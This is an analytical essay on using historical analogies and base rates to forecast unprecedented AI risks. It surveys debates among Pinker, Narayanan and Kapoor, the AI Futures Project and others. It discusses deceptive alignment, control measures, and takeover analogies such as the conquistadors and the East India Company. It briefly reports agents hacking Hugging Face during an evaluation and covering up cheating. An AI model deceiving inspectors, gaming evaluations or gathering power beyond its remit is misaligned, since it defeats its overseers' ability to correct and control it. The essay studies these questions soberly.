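# Historical analogies and outside-view reasoning about technological risks without precedent

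## Forecasting a risk that has never occurred

To judge how dangerous a new technology is, forecasters often look first at how older technologies turned out. This works badly for an unprecedented risk, meaning a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred. Artificial intelligence is the main case in dispute. Some people find it reassuring that no machine has yet overthrown the people who built it, even though inventors have built a great many machines and the public has feared a fair number of them. Others think this record shows almost nothing, because until recently no machine could have overthrown anyone, and the record of machines incapable of revolt is little evidence about one that might be capable of it.

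Zimmerman (2026), a technology investor writing in Palladium Magazine, leans toward reassurance. He argues that the fear of runaway AI is old, though people present it as new: the Greeks had Icarus, and the Jews of Prague had the Golem, a man of clay who escaped his maker's control. He grants that the fears have some basis, but holds that people decide what technology becomes and can always build something else. The stories suggest that people would worry about AI whether or not it were dangerous, which is a reason to give the worry little weight as evidence. But they don't show how often such fears came true. Even a count would need care, because people who know how a past scare ended tend to think the ending was obvious all along (hindsight bias).

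So the disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how much anyone can infer from the past about an event that has never happened. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this goes back to a high-school textbook that took far longer to write than planned.

### The curriculum team

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to design a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and run some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

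He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox had just written down an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. Now he recalled that about 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The members argued for a few minutes and went on as before. The book took eight years, by which time the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

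Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky later named these two approaches. The team's first estimates took the inside view, which forecasts a case from its own details and a model of how it works. In this case, the details were the number of chapters to write and the time the first two had taken. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which forecasts a case from how similar past cases turned out and ignores most details of the case. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo define the outside view as a focus on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". They argue that decision makers are strongly inclined to treat each problem as unique, and so to neglect those statistics.

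Kahneman also explains that the inside view went wrong because a string of divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy delayed the book. No planner could have listed these events in advance, and each was improbable. But something of the sort was likely to happen over several years, and the other teams' completion times already reflected such delays. The main attraction of the outside view is that it can allow for causes the forecaster has not thought of.

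The book took eight years, well within Fox's range, but he writes that this was "surely a fluke" and should not count as evidence for the method. He claims only that a properly chosen set of past cases will show roughly where the answer lies. Whether such forecasts are more accurate than those made by other methods is a separate, empirical question.

### Reference classes, base rates and priors

Suppose Fox had ten teams in mind (he gave no number), and four of them gave up. The ten teams are the reference class, the set of past cases with which one compares the new case. The base rate of failure, which is how often that outcome occurred in the class, is 4 in 10. Someone who knows only that the new team is a curriculum team should put its chance of failing at 40 percent. This is the prior, the probability one assigns before considering evidence specific to the case.

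Now suppose that the new team loses a senior member, and that three of the four failed teams and two of the six that finished had also lost one. Of those five teams, three failed, so the estimate rises from 40 to 60 percent.

The sum is easy, but taking one detail into account cut the reference class from ten teams to five. Counting only teams led by a psychologist would perhaps leave one past case, and counting only those whose subject no school had taught before may leave none. Forecasters have to trade closeness of fit against number of cases, and they can't work out from the arithmetic which details matter. Fox's colleagues were lucky that nobody in the room disputed that the other teams were the right comparison.

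For an unprecedented risk, the base rate is zero out of however many trials one counts. That does not make the probability zero, since every kind of accident that has ever happened had a first occurrence. The number of trials still matters, because zero accidents in a million trials is stronger evidence of safety than zero in three. The two camps disagree about which trials to count. There have been countless trials if every loom, steam engine and computer is included, but few, or on some views none, if only machines able to form and carry out a plan against their operators are. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the history of technology and still disagree about how much evidence of safety it provides.

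### What people call the outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, begins *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) with someone's remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one must rely on the outside view. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's, and a takeoff is its rise from there to something much more powerful.) Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work well if there were many past takeoffs to look at.

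On the original meaning of the term he is plainly right. The other speaker must have meant something else by it, and Kokotajlo's complaint is that people now mean almost anything. From memory of a few hundred conversations he drew up a list of what he had heard people call the outside view. Reference class forecasting is on it, the practice of reading a probability off the frequency of similar events. But so are these:

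- extending a trend line into the future;
- running several methods and averaging the results by feel;
- nudging an estimate to correct for a bias one suspects in oneself or one's friends;
- deferring to expert surveys, markets or conventional wisdom;
- the "anti-weirdness heuristic", on which a claim that sounds like science fiction is probably false;
- a prior that comes from intuition, with no class of cases behind it.

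Kokotajlo's matching list for the inside view is just as mixed. It ranges from detailed causal models to trusting a few people one happens to respect, and one well-known model of AI timelines appears on both lists. He guesses that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he hears involve a reference class. Nobody has checked that figure, but his concern does not depend on the exact number. Reference class forecasting has some scientific standing, and a speaker who says "on the outside view this is unlikely" borrows that standing for what may be only a feeling that the idea is odd. Kokotajlo recommends dropping both terms and naming the actual method.

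Analogy is one of the methods Kokotajlo wants people to name. He describes it as a reference class held to lower standards, in which the sample can be small and the likeness weaker. An analogy compares the new case with one or a few past cases, which are too few or too loosely similar to give a base rate. His example is a person who cannot decide whether AI is more like a technology or more like a new intelligent species. Either comparison may suggest what to look out for, but neither can produce a figure like Fox's 40 percent. Someone who goes straight from "AI is like the steam engine" to "so the risk is low" has skipped the step that should supply a number.

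One reader of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to give up those words. Another had kept using "inside view" and "outside view" because they mark a distinction worth keeping. This reader said that the methods on the outside list involve looking for patterns, while those on the inside list involve looking for mechanisms and making specific claims about how things work, and that neither kind is inherently better. Kokotajlo conceded that a milder version of his advice would be sensible but stood by the stronger one. He doubted that what the methods on each list have in common matters much to how far one should believe their results.

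The reply seems right but incomplete. It helps to know whether someone is arguing from a pattern or from a mechanism. But a pattern in this broad sense can be a trend, a survey or a hunch, whereas Kahneman's story only supports asking what happened to the other teams.

### Accident, misuse and unauthorised action

Anyone counting cases of machines turning against their makers must first decide what qualifies. The phrase covers at least three things. In an accident, a machine does harm that nobody intended, because it breaks or because its builders misjudged what it would do. In misuse, a person uses the machine to do harm. An unauthorised action is one that the machine itself chooses in pursuit of some goal and that its makers or operators did not permit.

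The old stories also divide into accidents, misuse and technology that acts on its own. Icarus has an accident when his wings melt. Zimmerman also retells the legend of the inventor who built a bronze bull for roasting people alive and showed it to King Phalaris, who tried it out on him. This is misuse, because the harm comes from the king's decision and not from a fault in the bull. The Golem is the only one of these creations that acts on its own.

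Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort the large-scale harms that AI might do to a society more carefully, according to who is accountable. They ask whether there is one identifiable group of creators, and whether those creators expected a large effect, expected harm, and wanted that harm. Harms that are "bigger than expected" or "worse than expected" are mostly accidents in this scheme, and weaponization by criminals or states is misuse. A separate type covers harm that no single group is responsible for. Their example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Because the scheme sorts by what the creators intended, it has no separate branch for a machine that selects a forbidden step. However, Critch and Russell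 observe that most research on societal-scale and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) has concentrated on a single advanced system whose aims diverge from those of the people it should serve.

An accident can differ only slightly from an unauthorised action. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by piling up bottles nobody will buy. The factory does only what its owner told it to do, so the bankruptcy is an accident caused by a faulty instruction. If the factory had locked the owner out of the control room to keep production up, that would have been an unauthorised action.

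Accidents and misuse of machines have a long, well-documented history, and nobody doubts that both have killed the machines' builders. The dispute is about unauthorised action by machines, especially on a scale that would leave people unable to regain control. The safety records of boilers and aircraft are records of accidents. They may be relevant to this dispute, but anyone who cites them needs to explain why.

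### The fear before there was a case

The worry is much older than any machine that could justify it. Critch and Russell trace it from the writers Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek to the scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) appeared in The Press in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the pseudonym Cellarius. It combines an analogy with natural selection and a trend in how fast machines develop. Butler argues that machines, from the lever to the great steamships, have developed far faster than animals or plants, and that people keep giving them more power to regulate themselves, so "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He predicts domestication rather than revolt: humans will be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans, and the machines will treat them kindly because they need people to feed and repair them. He still calls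 for the immediate destruction of every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this.

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920, a factory scientist secretly makes a few hundred artificial workers more like human beings. They lead the rest in a revolt that kills everyone on earth except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. The play introduced the word "robot". Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, reads it as an attack on mechanization by a man appalled by the weapons of the First World War. Čapek did not regard it as a forecast about machines. His robots were products of chemistry, and in a 1935 newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, he refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. It is therefore probably a mistake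 to cite him as an early prophet of machine revolt.

In two talks in 1951, Turing said that if machines came to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how much of this was teasing. He also noted that pigs or rats could in principle supersede us, but that we no longer worry about it because we have lived beside them for so long without their growing much more intelligent. He did not think we could be as confident about machines. He called the danger from them "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

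Wiener argued explicitly that assumptions about older machines did not carry over to newer ones. People had dismissed Butler's prediction, he wrote, because they assumed that a machine made by man must stay subject to man. But the machines of Butler's time involved only power, while the newer ones did a certain amount of thinking and communicating. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from its past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the man who had programmed it. He then reasoned from how such machines operate. They may act faster than their operators can understand or interrupt them, so the operators need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. He also drew analogies to clever slaves who ruled their Roman masters and to the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice.

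None of the four argued from a record of cases. Wiener came closest, citing a machine that had surprised its programmer, though only at a board game. The warnings may still be right, since an argument from mechanism can be sound before anything has happened, but nobody can check them by counting cases. Wiener thought it likely that learning machines would one day control the weapons in a push-button war, and he pointed out that their programmers would face the same lack of cases. They could not train the machines on real wars of that kind, because humanity would probably be gone by the time there had been enough of them to learn from.

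## The view that past technologies give little cause for alarm

Butler, Turing and Wiener reasoned about machines that did not exist yet, but people who find such fears overblown usually start from technologies of the past three centuries or so, such as the steam engine, the power grid, the airliner and the internet. Several of these killed a great many people, but none turned on its makers, and most grew safer as people learned to use them. If AI is another technology of this sort, we should expect accidents and misuse, followed by better engineering and regulation, but we should not expect machines to revolt.

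A separate argument is based on the track record of people who issue warnings. Prophets have announced the end of the world since biblical times, and more recent forecasters predicted mass starvation and the exhaustion of raw materials. Nearly all of them were wrong. By this reasoning, someone who announces that AI will destroy civilization is probably wrong too.

Writers often treat the argument from technologies and the argument from warnings as one, though they rest on different evidence and can fail separately. If AI differs from every earlier machine in some way that matters, the argument from technologies loses most of its force, but the argument from warnings does not, since earlier prophets also insisted that their case was different. And if more of the old warnings were sound than people remember, that would not change the safety record of airliners.

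### Pinker on doom and dominance

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes both arguments in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and gives most of the space to warnings. He notes that the story of technology punishing human pride runs from Pandora's box through Frankenstein to more than 250 Hollywood films about the end of the world. He also offers psychological reasons to expect false alarms. People judge how likely a disaster is by how easily they can picture it, so imagining more ways of dying makes death seem more likely. Audiences also tend to see forecasters of doom as serious and calm forecasters as naive. Pinker groups extinction by AI with the Year 2000 computer problem, which he regards as an almost baseless scare.

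Pinker considers climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved problems, and part of his complaint is that exotic scenarios compete with them for attention. He also thinks false alarms do damage. He writes that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the invasion of 2003. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks needless precautions are harmless, but it has no bearing on whether the warning about AI is false, which he needs arguments about AI itself to show.

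He argues that people who fear power-hungry machines are confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans have both, but a designed intelligence need not share the ambitions of an evolved one. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued similarly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that because artificial systems never had to compete for survival, there is no reason for them to have the instincts that make people want to rule.

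This seems right but incomplete, since Wiener's bottle factory had no lust for power either. A machine might seek control simply because control helps with almost any task. Pinker treats this possibility separately. He says it requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to give it "control of the universe without testing how it works". He says it also requires an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its makers meant.

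The point about misunderstanding is weaker than it looks. A salesman on commission may know that his firm wants him to be honest and still say whatever closes the sale. Similarly, a machine could understand what its makers wanted and still pursue what they had actually trained it to pursue. The point about testing is better, because engineers do test things, and few would put a new machine in control on its first day. But it assumes that a machine does no harm during the tests and behaves the same way afterwards. The first assumption failed in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

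A year after the book, Pinker answered his critics in *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), an essay for the magazine Quillette. He called an AI that displaces humans "a sci-fi fantasy" and argued that the technology of the day would not lead to one. Deep learning, in which a program adjusts huge numbers of internal weights to improve its answers, produced networks that didn't understand meaning. A translation network couldn't paraphrase a sentence or answer questions about it. Many experts thought the method had reached its limits, and Pinker expected its successors to represent ideas and goals explicitly, which would make them easier to control.

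That forecast has held up poorly. Language models trained by deep learning now routinely paraphrase and answer questions, and their goals are no easier to identify than before. Pinker also argues in his reply, without relying on any forecast, that a system "won't be truly intelligent" unless people can engineer it to respect their goals and can correct its mistakes. One can define intelligence that way, but a system that didn't meet the definition could still do a great deal of harm.

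He borrows a more useful point from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. If Isaac Newton could see an iPhone, he might guess that it would run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold, because he would not know its limits. People who imagine future AI are in Newton's position, and once they treat it as magic, nobody can refute their claims about it. This is a fair objection to stories in which AI can do anything, but it is a poor reason to expect little of AI, because Newton would also have gone wrong by reasoning from the clocks and lamps he knew.

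### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the argument from past technologies much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title is easy to misread because they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), the political scientist Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still sounds pretty abnormal. Narayanan replied that he and Kapoor take AI very seriously. They expect it to transform the world over decades, which gives people time to respond, and they reject the comparison of AI to a separate species.

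Narayanan and Kapoor's main analogy is electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity figures. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has to go through similar stages. Someone invents a method, someone builds a product with it, and then people and firms have to change how they work. In their view, a sudden advance in methods does little to speed up the later stages.

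They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors had already concluded. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, where mistakes were harmless. The cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because crashes during training could hurt people.

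Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They argue that safety depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people can decide how much of it to give a capable system. They list many ways to limit that power, including audits before and during use, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege", which gives each program access only to what its task requires.

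Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to explain why companies would bother with safety. American steamboat companies, mines, meatpackers and early airlines all competed at the expense of safety until regulation made them bear the cost of their own carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor see the pattern repeating with self-driving cars. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

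They admit that social media does not fit this view. Regulators were slow to act on it, partly because it is hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a given harm. They also leave military AI out of their analysis. These are large exceptions, since armed forces are an obvious place for a machine to acquire dangerous power.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative risk". They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

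They mean all this to describe the median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they think possible, and they decline to give probabilities. Someone could agree with their whole account of the typical case and still think there is a one-in-ten chance of losing control of AI.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The main published reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticized the phrase "outside view". The group expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and soon outgrow the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

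The group argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors, but in one study 76 percent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This shows that people can adopt AI quickly, but not how much they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor made that point about a similar figure. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

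The more serious objection is that slow adoption by hospitals may not matter, because the most important actors in the group's forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model to speed up its own research without waiting for factories to change their layout. Electricity offers no parallel, because dynamos were not used to design better dynamos.

The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive on real roads does not have to take two decades. Self-driving cars took that long because they needed far more experience than a person does to learn the same thing, and future systems may need less. This seems a sound reply to the example, though it does not show when such systems will arrive.

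The journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of the argument. He describes Narayanan and Kapoor as expecting AI to fit "inside the grooves dug by previous generations of technology", and agrees with them about jobs but not about the dangers of cyberattacks and engineered disease. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that they never meant their argument about slow diffusion to cover misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt the technology.

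Narayanan and Kapoor base their reassurance about misuse on a different precedent, the history of computer security. Computer worms once did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down some of the largest sites on the web. People responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster patching and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful and that the next one may be too.

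By the autumn of 2026, the AI-as-normal-technology view came with more conditions, which made it much less reassuring than the claim that technologies normally turn out all right. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem. It argues that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it, and is "cautiously optimistic" that this is possible.

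### Tools that cannot plan

Steam engines could not form a plan to rebel, so the fact that none ever did provides very little evidence about how a technology that can plan would behave.

Experience with other animals may still show how well a zoo is run, and staff who mend fences promptly and investigate every escape will do better with chimpanzees too. Much of the history that Narayanan and Kapoor cite is similar evidence about how institutions manage danger. The records of steamboats and aviation show that governments can make a dangerous industry safer, which is relevant to AI whether or not AI can plan. This makes their argument considerably better than a bare count of past machines that stayed under control.

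How far the lesson carries over depends on how those industries became safer. Roughly, boilers exploded, engineers worked out why, and the rules changed. This required failures that society could survive and trace to a cause. It also required boilers to behave the same way whether or not they were being inspected. A machine that can plan might behave well because it is being inspected, then act differently once it has more power.

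Researchers call this problem deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They argue that inspectors can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception, and that many safeguards lie outside the system altogether. They may be right, but because boilers can't try to deceive the people who inspect them, the history of steamboats is not evidence for this view.

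The AI Futures Project draws a related analogy to espionage. Ordinary computer security can assume that some components, such as the spam filter, are on the user's side. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its own staff, so it has to worry about loyalty however good its locks are. The group thinks that methods designed for ordinary software will fail in the same way against a very capable AI with hostile aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such an AI should never get that much power. Neither side can settle this by counting past machines, because they disagree about which ones are relevant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their own worldview as almost tautological, and remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them.

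Some writers class AI with other tools because they think it has no will of its own. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, finds little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, even though the agents in the Hugging Face case violated instructions and covered up cheating. Volition seems the wrong test. A chess program has no volition in any rich sense, yet it finds moves its programmer never thought of. The choice of reference class should depend on whether a machine can select a forbidden step and work around an obstacle to it. Some AI agents can now do this, at least in part. Older technologies are therefore a reasonable guide to accidents with AI, but a poor guide to unauthorised action by AI.

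### Prophecies that come with a mechanism

The bluntest statement of the argument from warnings is *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*, a 2010 post by taw on the forum LessWrong. Many readers of the forum expected a "singularity", roughly the arrival of machine intelligence that remakes the world. taw put this expectation in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a class taw described as huge, with a success rate of zero. taw therefore gave the singularity a very low probability and invited readers to find a class that would give it a higher one.

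No prediction of human extinction has come true, but that record is suspect because nobody would be left to observe a correct one (an observation selection effect). Predictions that a civilization would end have done better. Pinker himself notes that most civilizations that ever existed have perished, so anyone who kept predicting the end of one of them would eventually have been right.

taw granted that unprecedented things happen, but thought that nobody predicts them reliably, and gave the fall of the Soviet Union as an example. One reader objected that everyone he had known in the intelligence world of the late 1980s gave the country less than five years, or ten at most. The economist Robin Hanson asked whether anyone had documented this. Probably not, the reader replied. People remember successful predictions more readily than they record them, which is a problem for anyone who wants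 to claim that the prophets did better than zero.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts the outside view when the cases are alike. If a student always plans to finish homework ten days early but always finishes the day before it is due, the next assignment comes from "the same barrel" and will probably be finished the day before too. He argues that AI and the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel are not alike in this way. He says he could just as well group self-improving AI with the origin of life and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look foolish. He calls this exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis" and would rather argue about causes.

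In a 2005 mailing list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested collecting predictions of events that the predictor had called unprecedented and counting how many came true. The other replied that if no reference class is obvious, one can't make one up and call the result an outside view. This objection seems too strong, because such a count would at least show how much to trust people who say that nothing like this has happened before. But it would lump together people with good reasons for saying so and people with none.

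A good account of how something would work can outweigh a long record of failure, as an example from the comments on taw's post shows. In 1900 nobody had built a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, so counting past successes would have given both the same poor prospects. But several commenters noted that people had separate grounds for telling them apart, because birds show that things heavier than air can fly, while physics rules out perpetual motion.

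But bad accounts are also common. The people who predicted mass starvation had a mechanism, population outgrowing the food supply, and so did those who thought the world would run out of raw materials. According to Pinker, both left something out. Farming improved, and people who escaped poverty and illiteracy chose to have fewer children. When a material became scarce, its price rose, and buyers used less of it or found substitutes. One of taw's readers observed that it isn't hard to come up with a good-sounding argument for almost anything.

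Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 past warnings came true, and that 9 of those 10 had a plausible mechanism behind them. If only a tenth of the 990 false warnings had one, that makes 99 false warnings with a plausible mechanism. A new warning with a plausible mechanism then has a 9 in 108 chance of being right, or about 8 percent, compared with 1 percent for warnings in general. If half of the false warnings had a plausible mechanism, the chance is 9 in 504, or just under 2 percent. The record of false warnings lowers the probability in both cases, but by how much depends on how easily people come up with plausible mechanisms for warnings that turn out to be false.

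These figures only provide a starting point before examining the mechanism. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan hardly examines it when he tells Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk", about as worrying as an alien landing, which people fear mainly because of science fiction. He may be right about where the fear came from, but Hollywood has also made films about asteroid strikes, which are a real danger. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* draws a better lesson from its authors' years of disputing environmental predictions of doom. They recommend checking the assumptions behind each supposed path to catastrophe, and they expect the new risks to look more like the old ones than people admit.

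The AI Futures Project uses the early debate over COVID-19 as an example of people trusting the record too much. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" reasoned that most of the world does not change very quickly most of the time, so they thought the very bad scenarios unlikely, even if they could not say exactly why. The growthers were right. The group acknowledges that one could pick false alarms instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and it asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as a reason to assume safety.

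The growthers also had evidence that people who warn about AI mostly lack. Earlier epidemics had spread in the same way, and anyone could follow the new one in the daily case counts. Nobody has seen an AI improve itself until it escaped human control, but researchers can test parts of that mechanism separately. For example, they can test whether a model gets around restrictions to finish a task, or whether it speeds up the work of building its successor.

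## The view that precedents lie outside the history of machines

Some people who worry about AI think an advanced AI would be a new agent in the world rather than another tool like the steam engine, which could not make plans. They therefore look for precedents among soldiers, merchants, prehistoric hunters and other newcomers who could plan and had aims of their own. A few of these newcomers ended up in charge of the places they came to.

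Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, observes that many people who fear an AI takeover picture AI "as some kind of successor species to humanity". He thinks AI would be dangerous even as a tool, because it would speed up our understanding of the world, and the understanding that cures diseases can also help people kill. But his argument concerns misuse, whereas the fear of unauthorised action by AI depends on the comparison with agents, or something like it, being sound.

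### Miller's thirteen failure modes

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a catalogue of about a hundred such precedents. He complains that warnings about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) are easy to dismiss as fearmongering because it has never existed. In response, he lists thirteen ways it could go wrong and pairs each with cases in which something similar has already done serious harm. A typical entry summarises a case in a few sentences and then describes its AI counterpart. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the engine cleanly only during the test. Miller compares this to a model that behaves well whenever it infers that it is being evaluated.

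Eight of the thirteen modes concern loss of control:

- a large gap in power, as between the Spanish and the Aztecs;
- seeking power as a means to other ends, as revolutionaries do when they seize the army and the newspapers before attempting any reform;
- hired force that turns on its employer, as when Rome's Praetorian Guard auctioned off the throne;
- speed, as when a faulty trading program lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes while its staff watched;
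- rewriting the values of others, as some fungi do when they steer the ants they infect;
- selection for deception, as at Volkswagen;
- entrenchment, as with banks too big to fail;
- drift away from a founder's purpose, as at Harvard, which Puritans founded to train ministers.

Most of the others explain why people might build a dangerous AI, for instance because they are racing one another or the harm falls on bystanders.

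Some of these cases are much more relevant to AI than others. The trading program had no aims of its own, and Harvard's shift away from Puritanism did not cause anyone to lose control of a country. The cases that matter most to this dispute are those in which a newcomer gained lasting control over others, and three of them deserve closer examination.

### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Kokotajlo made the argument from the conquistadors in 2020. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He went to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. There he took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520, but he came back the next year with about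 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies, and won. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He ambushed the emperor at a meeting, gave orders to the empire through him for some months, and then killed him.

In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo responded to a simple model of military takeover that he kept encountering, in which anyone who wants to take over the world must first have more power than everyone else combined. The conquistadors had far less power than that. Their weapons were better, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain the result. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spanish did. He guesses that the missing factor was cunning in strategy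 and diplomacy, which the Spanish had learned from earlier conquests and their opponents had had no chance to learn. An AI with a similar advantage might not need robots or new weapons, because it could advise one human faction against another and end up effectively ruling the winning side.

Some of the comparison with the Spanish conquest carries over to AI. AI could become better than people at planning, the two could want incompatible things, and people's losses could be permanent. The Spanish later broke their treaties with the peoples who had fought beside them, and by then those peoples could no longer drive them out.

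Disease is the obvious difference. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. When a reader raised this, Kokotajlo replied that smallpox had struck Cortés's allies too and that he still had to fight his way into the city. He also cited a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand soldiers and without help from disease. But as Kokotajlo says himself, Afonso wanted to hold strategic ports and did not try to conquer whole empires, so none of the three cases shows an empire falling without an epidemic.

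The native allies are harder to assess. They supplied nearly all the soldiers at the siege, and they came because they hated Aztec rule. An AI would need people with a comparable reason to side with it, which is possible but can't be assumed. The sources are also a problem. According to Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, the Spanish described the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike to excuse what they had done. We should expect such writers to tell a story in which a few clever Spaniards outwit millions of gullible locals, whether or not it is true. The Tlaxcalans, Cortés's chief allies, may have seen the conquest more as their own war, in which some useful foreigners took part.

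AI companies make their models, and at present they can read the models' plans imperfectly, run many tests to see roughly what the models would do, and shut them down. The Aztecs had none of these advantages over Cortés. His conquest is therefore a precedent for what might happen if people lost these advantages, but it provides no evidence about how likely they are to lose them.

### The company that became a government

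The East India Company is closer to AI in this respect, because people created it on purpose and gave it a limited job. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after arranging for one of the ruler's generals to hold back. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used the money to pay for a larger army, which won it more territory to tax.

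Miller takes this as a natural template for AI systems that firms bring in to manage trade, logistics or finance. A system that controls the flow of money and information gains a little leverage at each step, until it governs without anyone having planned a coup. The Company wanted profit and found that holding territory helped it make one. This part of the analogy seems good because it doesn't require the newcomer to be smarter than everyone else or to have wanted power from the start.

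Distance also weakened the directors' control. A letter from Calcutta took about half a year to reach London, so they might hear of a war only after their men had won it. People supervising an AI could also learn of its actions too late to stop them, if it acts in seconds and they take hours to read what it did.

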